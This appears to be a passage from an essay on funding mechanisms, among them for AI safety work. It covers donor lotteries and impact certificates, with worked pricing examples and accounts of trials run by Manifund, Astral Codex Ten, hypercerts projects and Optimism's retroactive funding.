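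Adam Gleave won $100,000 in January 2018 and reported on his decisions that November. He wrote *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018) mainly for other donors, because several of the organisations he chose still had substantial funding gaps. The report also describes his search and how he planned to evaluate the grants. It won a prize from the Effective Altruism Forum and served as a model for Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a trader and economist in Hong Kong who won the $500,000 pot of January 2019.

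Rheingans-Yoo made his grants in phases. One grant of $45,000 went to the Asia-Pacific affiliate of the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. Rheingans-Yoo (2020) explains in *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1* that he looked for projects that other donors undervalued. In the second part of the report, he describes grants related to Covid-19 and asks for proposals for a third phase, nearly two years after the draw.

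Lottery winners could support any cause. Neither of Telleen-Lawton's grants was for AI safety, and Rheingans-Yoo's reports are mostly about food and the pandemic. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the $4.7 million reached AI safety. Even if all of it did, the total over seven years would be less than Manifund moved in 2025 alone. The lottery is therefore largely untested as a way of funding AI safety, though a group of AI safety donors could copy its rules.

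### Objections and replies

In *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries*, Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who used to take well-paid work in order to donate, argues that someone who researches a modest donation and publishes the results can learn a lot and influence larger funders, while people who enter a lottery and lose have no reason to do this research. He also doubts that winners will do it. As a large donor he was in much the same position as a winner, but he spent little extra time on research, and it did not change his views. He thinks the case for lotteries was stronger in 2016, when far fewer people worked full-time on allocating this money.

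The usual reply to the first point is to put only part of one's giving into the lottery. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt put most of his 2016 donations into the first lottery and allocated the rest himself, partly for practice. Splitting donations this way preserves some of the learning, but it doesn't answer Kaufman's second point. Kaufman's experience is only one case, but Telleen-Lawton's three-year delay also suggests that winning a large sum does not by itself give the winner time to spend it well.

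*Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort* argues that EA Funds chooses evaluators for their ability and keeps them long enough to improve, while a lottery winner is picked at random and starts from scratch. A donor who trusts a fund's managers should probably give to the fund. The lottery suits donors who do not know which fund to trust, or who think every fund overlooks something important. A winner who finds a good fund can still give it the whole pot.

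Variance is a fairly small problem for the donors. Nineteen of the twenty in the example will have somebody else decide where their $5,000 goes, and may regret it, but in return each got a fair chance to direct a much larger sum. The risk matters more to the guarantor, who may have to add a large amount at a bad time. One commenter on Deere's announcement estimated that doubling a pot from $100,000 to $200,000 roughly quadruples the cost of this risk.

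Many people worry that a donor with strange views will win. With fixed blocks, one person's entry does not change anyone else's chance of winning or the size of their prize, so an entrant's $5,000 does not help that donor. Even if the other nineteen would waste the money, the twentieth still directs $5,000 on average. The worry is better founded for the lottery as a whole. A comment on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* suggests that one winner, even after more thought, might allocate the pot worse than all the donors would have separately. Twenty separate gifts also spread the risk of a bad judgment. Shulman accepted that helping a donor to give on a larger scale could do harm if they would fund something harmful and could do more damage with a large grant than a small one.

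A different way of choosing the winner would not necessarily solve this. *Alternatives to donor lotteries* lists several methods, including a vote among the contributors and a draw in which everyone has the same chance. But an equal draw would give a $1,000 donor as much influence as a $10,000 donor, so large donors would have less reason to join.

The remaining protection is the charity's check on winners' recommendations. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) promised to follow them unless it had a good reason not to, even for recipients outside effective altruism, because people would not enter if they expected to be overruled. But in *Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery*, CEA warned that it was likely to be somewhat averse to riskier grants, and offered winners in Britain and the US a donor-advised fund as a more flexible route. This option made unusual grants easier but weakened the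 check on harmful ones.

Winners did not need anyone outside the process to approve their reasoning. Some entrants in 2017 wanted winners to publish it, while others said they would be less keen to enter if they felt accountable for their choice. Deere decided to encourage reports but not require them. Giving What We Can later made every winner's recommendations public, even when the winner stayed anonymous, but kept explanations optional. Other donors therefore might not learn why a winner had chosen an organisation, or which ones the winner had rejected.

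## How an impact certificate is issued, priced and sold

The winner of a donor lottery still has to predict which projects will succeed, whereas a retroactive funder waits for the results. Few people can afford to work unpaid until then. An impact certificate lets them raise money at the start by selling shares in whatever the funder eventually pays.

Christiano (2014), in *Certificates of impact*, proposed that anyone who does something good could declare a certificate for it, then keep, sell or divide the certificate. Funders who took part would treat owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the good deed. A funder who would spend $100 to make something happen should therefore be just as willing to spend $100 on the certificate after somebody else has done it. To be valid, a certificate must be issued by the people who did the work and be the only one for that work.

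Under this rule, a grant amounts to buying a certificate before the work is done, and a prize amounts to buying it afterwards. A funder can also combine the two by buying part of a certificate cheaply to get a project started and more of it later. Christiano did not explain how to set up such a market, but others have since worked on the details.

### From issue to final sale

Suppose a team wants to build a tool that tests AI models for a particular fault. The work will cost $10,000 and has a 30 per cent chance of success. A foundation would pay $60,000 for a tool that works.

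The team describes the project, including who will do what and by when, and issues a certificate split into shares. An investor buys all the shares for $12,000, which covers the team's costs and leaves it $2,000. After the team does the work, the foundation looks at the result. If the tool works, the foundation, as the final buyer, pays the investor $60,000 for the shares and keeps them. If the tool fails, the shares are worthless.

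The expected proceeds from the sale are 30 per cent of $60,000, or $18,000. The investor therefore expects a profit of $6,000 on the $12,000 invested, a return of 50 per cent.

| | Tool works (30%) | Tool fails (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's surplus | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Investor's profit or loss | +$48,000 | −$12,000 | +$6,000 |
| Foundation's payment | $60,000 | $0 | $18,000 |

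The investor carries almost all the financial risk and will most likely lose the whole investment. Backing many projects makes an overall loss less likely. Someone who put $120,000 into ten such projects with unrelated chances of success would lose money only if fewer than two succeeded, which would happen about 15 per cent of the time. The foundation never pays for a tool it can see has failed, though it may misjudge the result.

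The investor also has to trust the foundation. If there is only a two-thirds chance that it will still want the tool and have the money, the expected sale price falls to $12,000 and the investor has no reason to take part.

By waiting, the foundation learns whether the tool works. It also learns from the early price, since an investor who pays $12,000 for a chance of $60,000 presumably thinks the tool has at least a 20 per cent chance of working, unless the purchase is partly a donation. After many sales, the foundation can see which investors choose well. Christiano also hoped that people would research certificates they thought too cheap, buy them, publish their findings and resell at a higher price. The foundation doesn't learn from any of this whether the team would have built the tool anyway.

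### When it makes sense to pay later

The foundation in the example spends $18,000 on average on a project it could have funded for $10,000. For ten such projects, direct grants would cost $100,000 and produce three working tools on average. Buying the certificates for the three successful projects would cost $180,000. Of the extra $80,000, investors would keep $60,000 and the teams $20,000.

Certificates therefore save a foundation money only if it is much worse than investors at choosing projects. If only one in ten of its own $10,000 grants succeeded, three working tools would cost it $300,000. It breaks even if one in six succeeds, since six grants then buy one working tool for $60,000.

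If each project costs C and a fraction p of the funder's own choices would succeed, the funder should pay at most C/p for a success. An investor whose choices succeed a fraction q of the time needs at least C/q per success to break even, so a price that suits both exists only if q is greater than p. *Impact Markets* (Alexander, 2022) gives an example in which malaria projects cost $1 million each and a quarter of them succeed, but a skilled investor can find ones that succeed half the time. The funder should pay up to $4 million for a success and the investor needs at least $2 million, so any price in between leaves both better off.

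The formula leaves out the time a funder saves by not assessing proposals that will fail. *Retroactive funding impact quantification and maximization* lists this saving as one of three gains an impact market should produce. The other two are risk capital that would otherwise have gone into ordinary businesses and effort that people would otherwise not have spent on useful work.

Supporters of retroactive funding argue that judging the past is easier than predicting the future. Alexander points out that penicillin obviously worked and flying cars obviously did not. A foundation that knows little epidemiology may find it hard to choose between proposals for curing a disease, but it can check afterwards whether the disease is gone. Investors who know the subject risk their own money predicting which proposal will work. Supporters also expect certificates to encourage ambitious work. Hypercerts'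 *Vision & Whitepaper* argues that grants covering only a project's costs give people little reason to attempt something that will probably fail but would be very valuable if it succeeded.

This case is much weaker for projects that everyone already recognises as good. Alexander points out that investors add nothing by buying shares in them, and whoever buys first collects a profit that would otherwise have stayed with the funder. Christiano saw a related problem in mature markets, where the price of a kind of work should settle at the cost of getting a little more of it done. People who can do the work unusually cheaply will then make a profit, even though some of them would have done it for nothing. His example was physicists who produce cosmology as a by-product of other research and sell the certificates to people who fund cosmology. He guessed that paying such people would still be worthwhile,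 because it would also bring out cheap and useful work that nobody was doing.

Dawn Drescher, who has worked on building an impact market, accepts that certificates suit individuals and young organisations without a track record better than established ones. If nine in ten projects of a given kind succeed, a funder will not pay much extra for a success, and an investor is unlikely to know enough about any one project to profit. Certificates are therefore a poor fit for bednet distribution by a well-known charity and for most grants to large AI safety organisations.

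Manifund (2026) uses the research group Timaeus to show what early backers might have earned. Timaeus raised about $600,000 in 2023, including $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. Roughly half of Resolution's founders came from Timaeus and half from AISI. Manifund credits a fifth of the grant, $32 million, to Timaeus, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. At that multiple, the regrants would be worth $7.6 million.

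The calculation treats a grant for future research as the price of past work. Coefficient did not offer to buy out the early donors, which would have taken another $7.6 million. The figure also depends on Manifund's guess about Timaeus's share and on its assumption that Timaeus sold the same fraction of its "impact equity" each year. The figure is better evidence that the regrantors found Timaeus early than that a final buyer would have paid them 53 times their money.

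### What the owner of a share owns

Christiano's certificate represents all the good a project did. According to the EA Forum's *Certificate of impact*, whoever buys a certificate can claim credit for the project's impact, and the organisation that did the work has to acknowledge this. Alexander doubts that people would accept such transfers of credit. If a biologist cures malaria, part of her credit is being known as a brilliant biologist, and Harvard would not give a professorship to whoever bought her certificate. People would also be angry if a billionaire claimed to have built a water pump that a Kenyan teenager had made for his village.

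One alternative is to sell only the credit for funding the project, so that the scientists keep the credit for the science. Another is for teams to adopt a convention of selling at most half of a certificate and keeping the rest as a kind of moral credit. The choice matters little to an investor who only wants a profit, as long as the final buyer accepts what is being sold.

A vague description is a bigger problem for investors, because it could let the team sell the same work twice. In Drescher's example, somebody sells the impact of a fundraiser for a particular charity and later sells the impact of a fundraiser at a particular trade fair, when both are the same event. She proposes that each certificate name one concrete piece of work, and that everyone with a legal claim to that work issue the certificate together. This is easy for a paper with two authors but harder for leafleting, since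 people who become activists after reading a leaflet may later want to sell certificates for their own leafleting.

### The founders' share

The team in the example sold all its shares, but it could have sold only enough to cover its costs. An investor who wants a 50 per cent return on $10,000 needs shares with an expected sale price of $15,000, which is five-sixths of $18,000. The team could then keep one-sixth of the shares, worth $10,000 if the tool works and $3,000 on average, instead of the certain $2,000 it gets by selling everything. Keeping a share also gives the team a stronger reason to do the work well, but a team that needs the $2,000 for rent may prefer to sell.

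Alexander is undecided about whether founders should get rich this way. It would encourage people to start good projects, but the money comes from funders who could have spent it on more projects. He calculates that charitable work would cost twice as much if founders usually kept half of their shares. One of his reviewers gave the example of an excellent AI safety researcher on a six-figure salary, whose work foundations might value at $10 million a year. If the market succeeded, foundations might have to pay more than ten times as much for the same research. Alexander's alternative is a convention that founders raise only what they need, including a fair salary.

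### Fixed prices, auctions and thresholds

A fixed price is simple, but the team has to guess what the shares are worth. In an auction, competing investors push the price up. If the winning bid for the tool project is $15,000, the winner's expected return falls to 20 per cent and the team keeps $5,000. An auction works less well when only one investor is interested, which is likely for small and obscure projects. For founders who do not want to negotiate, Alexander suggests a standard deal in which they sell a set percentage on set terms, as startups do when they join the accelerator Y Combinator.

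A commenter on Christiano's post proposed an auction in which the price can only rise and the owner must sell to anyone who offers more. The first buyer might pay the creator $1,000. If a second buyer then pays $1,100, the first gets $1,000 back and the creator receives the other $100. If a foundation then pays $10,000, the second buyer gets $1,100 back and the creator receives the other $8,900. The creator ends up with the full $10,000 and cannot lose by selling too early. But early buyers never make a profit, so only people willing to donate have a reason to buy first. Drescher's compromise lets creators decide how much of each price rise they take. A contributor to *Impact certificates on a blockchain* likewise leaned towards offering several kinds of auction and then concentrating on the most popular.

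When several investors share a project, each needs to know that the others will pay. In Alexander's example, a malaria team needs $500,000 for a factory before it can make any medicine, so raising $400,000 would achieve nothing. He favours an assurance contract like those Manifund has tried, but without the bonus for pledgers when a project misses its funding target.

Investors who back a project's successful first stage can lose money if a later expansion fails. Suppose spending $1 million would cure malaria in Senegal, producing $5 million of benefit, but spending a further $9 million to do the same across West Africa would fail. If all investors hold the same kind of share, those who backed the Senegal plan own a tenth of the total and receive $500,000, losing half their money although they predicted everything correctly. Alexander proposes a separate certificate for each stage.

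### How the final buyer commits

The $60,000 in the example was a firm promise, but funders may prefer to commit a fixed total. Alexander considered setting aside $1 million and dividing it among successful projects after a year. If investors put in $1 million between them, they would break even on average, but if they put in $10 million, they would get back ten cents on the dollar, however good the projects were. A cap on total investment would prevent this, but it would also exclude good projects.

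A very large foundation could instead promise to buy everything above a certain standard. Investors would then depend on the foundation keeping that standard, which a new chief executive might raise. Alexander's ideal is many independent buyers, so that one buyer's change of policy matters little. In the 2024 round of his ACX Grants, Manifund named five possible final buyers in advance, including SFF and the LTFF.

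### Paying for results or for a good bet

If final buyers pay only for results, investors may profit from projects that do more harm than good on average. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $100,000 worth of good or $300,000 worth of harm. On average, it does $100,000 of harm. But if an investor can buy its certificate for $20,000 and sell it for $100,000 when the project goes well, the investor's average profit is $30,000, because the investor does not pay for the harm when the project goes badly.

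Drescher proposes a pricing rule called attributed impact, which takes into account what people could reasonably have expected at the start. *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* summarizes the rule as saying that a project's attributed impact can never exceed the impact that market participants expected beforehand. The certificate of a risky project with negative expected impact would therefore be worth nothing even if the project turned out well, so nobody would invest in it.

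Applied literally, however, the rule would also exclude the testing tool. If a working tool is worth $60,000 and the project has a 30 per cent chance of success, its expected value at the start is $18,000, so the foundation would pay at most that much for a success. The expected proceeds from the sale would then be $5,400, about half of what the project costs. A project with the same cost and the same value if it succeeded would need about a 41 per cent chance of success for an investor to expect to break even, so the rule would shut out many of the long shots that certificates are meant to encourage.

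A later wording, which Drescher calls the Impact Attribution Norm, could avoid this problem. It counts an action as valuable only if it looked robustly positive beforehand. A buyer could require projects to pass this test and then pay for the actual result. The tool would pass and still earn $60,000, and the dangerous project would fail. However, Drescher's commentary still takes the lower of the expected and actual impact, so a buyer adopting the norm would need to announce which version it uses. The norm also measures impact against an ordinary course of events, to stop people from threatening to do harm and then selling certificates for holding back.

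### Tax and securities rules

Impact shares may count as securities. In its 1946 *Howey* decision, the US Supreme Court held that a scheme is an investment contract when people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. A share bought to resell to a foundation seems to fit, so anyone selling such shares to the American public would probably have to register them or qualify for an exemption. An investor who hopes for a profit also presumably cannot deduct the purchase as a donation.

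The 2024 ACX Grants round had a simpler design that paid investors' winnings in charitable dollars, which they could only give away. This should reduce both problems, since nobody profits personally. It also gives up one of the scheme's main benefits, because people seeking an ordinary investment have no reason to take part. The remaining investors are donors who want more money to give, much as successful regrantors want larger budgets.

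Drescher describes a way to keep both kinds of investor. A suitable intermediary would hold the money and issue a donation receipt only when a certificate's owner permanently retires it, giving up the right to resell it. Profit-seeking investors could sell their certificates without claiming a receipt, and a final buyer could retire the certificate and claim one.

### Hypercerts

Hypercerts are a standard way of recording certificates on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. According to Protocol Labs' post *Hypercerts*, each one records the work, who did it and when, the impact it had and over what period, and any rights that come with ownership, which might include the right to display the certificate in public.

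The standard does not fix a price, a type of auction or a final buyer. In the draft report *Hypercerts* (2022), the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) argued that this would let people try different funding methods while keeping a permanent record of who had claimed what. A foundation that paid for a project in advance and another that rewarded it years later could both use the same record. A shared record would also make double-selling easier to detect, provided that teams described their work consistently, but it would not create demand for certificates. Protocol Labs thought funders would buy them for prestige, because they had promised to, or because they understood the benefits of the whole system.

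Hypercerts can also work without investment. Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software, describes one such design in *Hypercerts for public goods funding*. Anyone who gave a project at least $1 can claim part of its certificate but cannot sell it. The project keeps half and can sell that half once. Supporters' shares are in effect receipts, which avoids speculation but gives nobody a financial reason to back a project early.

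### Retroactive funding without shares

A funder can reward finished work without certificates. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, developed this approach with Optimism, a network built on Ethereum. *How Retro Funding Works* describes how members of Optimism's Citizens' House divided money among projects that had already helped the network. The argument is that voters can agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be. The first round had 22 voters, many more than a typical grant committee but far fewer than a public vote (Buterin, *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1*, 2021). In January 2026 Optimism paused the funding for at least 12 months (*Season 9*, 2026), and it later paused the Citizens' House indefinitely (*Governance Update #12*).

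The voters also needed a pricing rule. Optimism's *RetroPGF* uses the slogan "impact = profit", meaning that people should earn in proportion to the good they do for the network. A project that created $100,000 of value and had already earned $70,000 from it should therefore receive the remaining $30,000. Christiano's buyer would not subtract earlier earnings, since his price depends only on what the work is worth. Optimism's version saves money on projects that already pay for themselves, but it requires voters to estimate each project's value in dollars. OSO's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, by a team that studied the rounds, found that people were good at judging which of two projects was more valuable but bad at judging by how much.

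The original 2021 proposal included something like a certificate. According to the EA Forum, a project could issue its own token and receive its reward through that token. People who bought the token early would in effect be betting on how much the project would later receive, and several funders could reward the same project. Optimism later argued that the prospect of a reward would help builders raise money from early investors, but its voters allocated the funds without certificates.

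Leaving out the shares avoids most of the difficulties over credit, founders' profits and securities law, but the team must then finance its own work. Without an investor, the team building the testing tool would have to find $10,000 and accept a 70 per cent chance of losing it. Alexander thinks such a scheme mostly rewards cheap things people might have done anyway. Owocki (2026) supports the approach in *Retroactive Funding* but lists the timing of payments among its unsolved problems.

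## Trials of impact certificates and retroactive funding

Few people have tried impact certificates with real money, and every trial has been small. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, bought the first certificates in 2015. Scott Alexander revived the idea in 2023 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten (ACX), and Manifund ran the market for him and then for several other groups. The table covers the five trials with the clearest records.

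| Trial | Final buyers' offer | Projects | From investors | Buyers paid | Organisers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Purchase, 2015 | $10,000 | 8 applied in round one | Nothing | $5,000 before the last round | Valuations very rough |
| ACX forecasting mini-grants, 2023 | At least $20,000 | 18 | $33,220 | About $31,000 | 4/10 (Alexander), 7/10 (Manifund) |
| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | $225,000 in prizes | 5 | Not published | Nothing | 2/10 |
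| Manifold Community Fund, 2023–24 | About $30,000 | 12 | Not published | $16,000 | A simple prize would have done |
| ACX Grants 2024 market | No fixed sum | 12 | About $50,000 | No payout announced | Okay, but too few investors |

### The Impact Purchase

Christiano and Grace planned to spend $10,000 over the year, in several rounds. In *$10k of experimental EA funding*, they promised to publish the results of each round and to reconsider every application in later rounds unless the applicant withdrew it.

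Sellers named the lowest price they would accept. In *2015 impact purchase*, Christiano and Grace (2015) planned to choose among them by a truthful auction, in which sellers gain nothing by asking for more than their real minimum. Such an auction usually pays each winner the highest price they could have asked and still won, so the asking price affects whether a seller wins but not how much they receive.

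Eight people applied to the first round, for work including research, translation, teaching and party planning. According to The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase first round results* (2015), the buyers paid $600 for half of a blog post by Ben Kuhn on whether donation matching works. They also paid $400 for 3 per cent of the wrap parties that Oliver Habryka, who later ran Lightspeed Grants, had organised for readers of a popular online novel about rationality. These prices imply values of $1,200 for the whole post and about $13,300 for all the parties.

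Kuhn told his readers that they should consider the post only half as much of a good deed on his part, because the buyers now owned half of its good consequences. He treated the transfer of credit literally, as Christiano had intended.

Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Rounds 1 – 5*, valued projects partly by estimating how much extra money the projects had led people to donate. Their difficulties included accuracy, bias, work by several people and finding enough applicants. They had asked readers of the first results not to read much into their choices, because they had to consider many things quickly to keep the effort in proportion to the money. That round spent $1,000, or $125 per application.

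The Impact Purchase (2015) had spent half of its budget when the organisers announced a simpler final round for December. Sellers would send one sentence, an optional link and a price, and the buyers would investigate only the projects they were most likely to buy. Evaluating finished work had evidently still taken a lot of effort.

The trial had no investors. Christiano and Grace paid people directly for work they had already done, and in at least the first round, the sellers had mostly done it without expecting to be paid. The purchases therefore show that a buyer and a seller can agree on a price for past work, but not whether the prospect of a sale would bring in money for new work.

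### The forecasting mini-grants

Investors first took part in 2023. Alexander chose forecasting as the subject because he felt able to judge it, and Manifund built its website in two weeks to run the market.

Alexander set out the terms in *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* on Astral Codex Ten. Founders would propose projects costing between $250 and $20,000, investors would bid for shares in March, and judges would value whatever the founders had finished by 1 September. Alexander would then spend three times the total investors had put in, up to $20,000, and divide the money in proportion to the judges' valuations.

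The limit largely determined investors' expected returns. If they bought all the shares, as a group they would triple their money by investing up to about $6,700, break even at $20,000, and lose money on average above that. Alexander warned them of this but said he would not stop anyone who wanted to invest more.

Only accredited investors could buy shares, which in practice meant people worth more than $1 million or with an income of at least $200,000 in each of the past two years. The FTX Future Fund had obtained a legal opinion that impact markets were lawful under this restriction. Alexander did not fully trust the opinion, because he thought the lawyers worked for FTX, and he promised to refund up to $20,000 if the government stopped the trial.

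Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. After the deadline, five judges, including Alexander, valued each project, and he offered to buy the certificates at the median valuation. At those prices, only one project made a profit for its investors. Alexander and Austin Chen then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, by $10,000 in total, which brought the number of profitable projects to three. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* gives figures for these three and for one of the better-performing unprofitable projects.

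| Project | Investors paid | Investors received | Founder received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 | Nothing |
| OPTIC, a forecasting tournament for students (largest investor only) | $3,306 | $6,072 | $2,024 |
| Manifolio, a tool that works out how much to bet on a prediction market | $4,000 | $6,900 | $2,300 |
| A study of how well people forecast long-run effects | $3,000 | $2,000 | $0.66 |

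The founders' shares imply that the buyers valued OPTIC and Manifolio at $9,200 each. These two projects and the Maryland classes account for $25,900, or 83 per cent, of the roughly $31,100 the buyers offered. The buyers valued the 13 projects outside the judges' top five at only about $2,200 in total.

Investors as a group lost at least 19 per cent of the $33,220 they paid. The buyers offered $31,100, but part of that went to founders who had kept shares. The founders of OPTIC and Manifolio alone received $4,324, which left at most about $26,800 for investors. Alexander suggested that some investors may have meant to make a donation.

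Max Morawski, founder of the most profitable project, set its price too low. He sold all of the Maryland project for $300, expecting about ten students, but sixty came. His investor made 25 times his money while Morawski earned nothing from the sale, so Alexander invited him to request reimbursement for some of his other expenses.

Marcel, the founder of the Base Rate Times, a news-style page of prediction-market odds, made the opposite mistake by valuing his project at $20,000. Nobody invested, and he built it with his own money. The judges thought it was worth $6,000, more than all but a few of the projects in the market. Alexander noted that in an ordinary grant round Marcel could simply have asked for enough to cover his costs.

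Investors also put $8,000, the largest sum for any project, into subsidising real-money prediction markets on Polymarket. The project went as planned, but the judges could not see what it added to the many that already existed. Since it was not among the top five, its investors must have lost at least $5,700.

Alexander gave the trial four out of ten. Founders got their money, nobody complained of being cheated, and nobody found a way to exploit the rules. But he and Chen disagreed with the investors' choices overall, and he found this damning, because investors are supposed to pick what the final buyer will want. He also thought the market was too artificial, with a single buyer, a fixed sale date and a small budget.

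The buyers lost little from those choices, since they paid almost nothing for the projects they did not want. Investors bore the loss, as they should in theory. The result is less reassuring for philanthropy as a whole, because most of the $8,000 still went to work that the judges thought was of little use, and an investor who wanted to do good could have given the money elsewhere.

In its review of 2023, Manifund rated the trial more favourably, at seven out of ten, mainly because everything had worked. It thought the projects were slightly weaker than those in Alexander's first round of ordinary grants, but could not tell whether this was because of the certificates, the smaller budget or the narrower subject.

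### Certificates for essays and community projects

While the mini-grant founders were still working, Manifund tried selling certificates in contest entries. Open Philanthropy was offering $225,000 in its AI Worldviews Contest for essays that might change its views on AI. Entrants could sell the right to any prize and guarantee themselves some money early. Scene Wiki's *Manifund*, an automatically compiled archive, reproduces an example of Alexander's in which a writer with a 10 per cent chance of winning $50,000 has an entry worth $5,000. A buyer who puts the chance at 20 per cent would value it at $10,000, so the two could agree on $7,500.

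Manifund approached Open Philanthropy too late to become an official partner and had to contact the essayists itself. Most declined. Only five essays had certificates and none won, so certificate holders received no prize money. Manifund rated the attempt two out of ten and concluded that a large prize from a well-known funder was not enough to start a market.

An investor who buys a share in a finished essay does not fund its writing. The sale works as insurance for the author, which may help someone who needs money before the judges decide, but it leads to more work only if authors plan on it from the start. Manifund noticed this weakness and tried again with an official partner, the newsletter ChinaTalk, which offered $6,000 for essays making bold predictions about China.

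Manifund expected 50 to 100 entries to the ChinaTalk contest but lists nine on its website. No investors took part, and the certificates confused the contestants. Most entries did not use predictions as Manifund had wanted. The contest produced a winner, but it would have done so without certificates.

The Manifold Community Fund, which ran from November 2023 to February 2024, rewarded projects that helped users of Manifold's prediction market. Manifund tested three changes to the design there:

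- The judges made offers every month, not only at the end. Creators liked the comments, but the judges valued only the work done so far, so nobody accepted an offer before the final round. The Manifold team also grew tired of judging, and fewer of them took part each month.
- Software stood ready to buy or sell shares at any time. People traded more, but the prices were too high, because nobody could bet against a project unless they already owned shares in it.
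- Creators named their own price instead of holding an auction. This was easier to understand, but a creator who asked for too much might raise nothing, and people ended up more confused.

The fund paid $16,000 to 12 projects. The best of these had raised no money from investors, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

### The market attached to ACX Grants 2024

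For the next trial, Alexander planned to ask established funders to treat buying a certificate as an ordinary grant, so that investors could predict their choices from their past grants. Manifund's pitch, Manifold Markets' *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders*, sought buyers from fields outside effective altruism's usual focus, such as biology and social science. Five funders eventually agreed to consider buying: the next round of ACX Grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and two other funds run by the same organization, one for animal welfare and one for building the effective altruism movement.

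Alexander first gave $1.35 million to 33 projects as ordinary grants. Applicants he had turned down could then offer certificates. Manifund eventually listed 53 and reports that investors funded 12 of them to the minimum the founders had set. The investors paid about $50,000 in total, at prices that valued the 12 projects at about $200,000.

The buyers' rule was to treat an award for finished work like a grant made in advance, adjusted for the chance of success. In Alexander's example, which Manifund quotes, the Long-Term Future Fund would give a proposed AI safety conference $20,000 in advance and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of going well. If an investor pays for the conference and it does go well, the fund buys the certificate for $40,000. Alexander says the buyer multiplies by the chance of success, but the example correctly divides by it, since a project that has succeeded is worth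 more than one that might still fail.

This sets the price at the most a funder should pay for a success, so the buyer expects to spend, on average, what the grant would have cost. An investor who buys the whole certificate for the amount of that grant gets back an average of q/p dollars for each dollar, where p is the buyer's estimate of the chance of success and q is the true chance. In the conference example, an investor who agrees with the fund's estimate of 50 per cent expects to break even. If the true chance is 75 per cent, the investor gets back an average of $30,000 on $20,000, a 50 per cent gain. If it is 40 per cent, the average is $16,000, a 20 per cent loss.

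The rule is fair to the buyer, but it does not reward investors for taking risk, waiting a year, or spending time looking for projects. Unlike the mini-grant investors, these investors could win only charitable dollars.

In practice the odds were probably worse, because founders kept a large part of the shares. The prices imply that investors owned about a quarter of the 12 projects, so they would break even only if buyers paid about $200,000 in total, four times what the investors had put in. Suppose a project raises $4,000 for a quarter of its shares. The buyer would have granted it $4,000 in advance and thinks it has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, the buyer pays $8,000 for the whole certificate, so the investors get $2,000 and lose half their money. The investment could be worthwhile only if the buyer would have granted much more than the project raised.

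The rule also allowed a less generous reading. Manifund summarised it as judging each finished project like a proposal that was certain to succeed. A foundation that knew the $20,000 conference would go well might still give it only $20,000. An investor paid on that basis would never make a profit and would lose half the money on average.

The rule was also unclear about projects that a buyer would not have funded at all. Every project in the market had already failed to win a direct grant from Alexander, whose next round was one of the buyers. Investors who know more than the funder could be most useful in judging such projects, but this selection also removed most of the obviously good ones. Manifund thought the mixture of subjects and the vague criteria made it harder for investors to compare projects or guess what buyers would pay.

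Halfway through, Manifund saw that few people were investing, so it recruited 24 volunteers and gave each of them $500 to invest, with any profit going to a charity of their choice. Anton Makiievskyi, a donor, paid for all the budgets and gave one volunteer another $5,000 after reading his comments. This was in effect a small regranting programme funded by one donor, and it supplied about $17,000, a third of all the money invested.

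Manifund was delighted with the volunteers' work. The 17 volunteers who answered a survey rated their enjoyment at 3.8 out of 5 on average, but some found the auctions and valuations extremely confusing, and some strongly disliked being asked to seek a profit. Most of the projects needed far more than $500, and the volunteers did not coordinate well enough to fund them together.

Payouts should have followed in 2025. The trial was meant to show how investors fare with several independent buyers, but there seems to be no public account of what the five funders bought, or whether they bought anything. The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed, so anyone still holding a certificate has one fewer potential buyer.

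### Hypercerts, GiveWiki and Optimism

One of the 18 mini-grant projects was itself a trial of hypercerts, the blockchain standard for recording certificates. For this project, Devansh Mehta was building a market in which funders could pay for the effects of investigative journalism and other small projects in India. The Ethereum Foundation had already given him a fellowship.

The five judges disagreed sharply about Mehta's work. Marcus Abramovitch valued it at $50,000, more than twice what the others assigned to all 18 projects combined. He thought Mehta had built the first complete market of this kind, though he noted that few funders had come and that many certificates were in Indian languages that were hard to translate. The other judges gave much lower figures, and the median was $1,000. The average would have been at least $10,000. Using the median keeps one enthusiastic judge from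 raising the price a buyer pays, but it also discounts a high valuation when only that judge is well informed.

Mehta's project was unfinished, so the judges had to predict its success, as an ordinary grantmaker would. Alexander thought this had failed both Mehta and the idea of impact markets. He offered Mehta and his main investor a choice between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 later, depending on how the project turned out. The same problem will arise in any round with a fixed sale date, since research projects and new institutions are rarely finished within six months.

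Dawn Drescher and her colleagues built a market for AI safety projects that later became GiveWiki. GiveWiki ranks projects by the support they have from donors who have chosen well in the past. A donor who finds a good project early gains influence over the ranking rather than a share of a future payment. Like impact certificates, this system is meant to identify people with good judgment, but it has no final buyer, so it cannot pay investors back.

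Optimism's retroactive funding rounds, which did not use certificates, were far larger. The first paid $1 million to 58 projects in 2021. The second paid 10 million OP, the network's token, to 195 projects in 2023, and the third paid 30 million OP to 501 projects in January 2024. The third round was worth around $100 million at the token's price at the time, thousands of times what the mini-grant buyers spent.

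In the third round, voters had to consider more than 600 applications, and a project needed votes from at least 17 voters to receive anything. No voter could study every project, and the threshold favoured projects that voters had already heard of. In the fourth round, Optimism asked voters to choose which measures of use should count, and software applied those measures to the projects. Voters no longer had to judge hundreds of projects one by one, but the method works only where usage is easy to count, as it is for software on a blockchain. It would be much harder to apply to alignment research, where a paper can matter a great deal even if few people read it.

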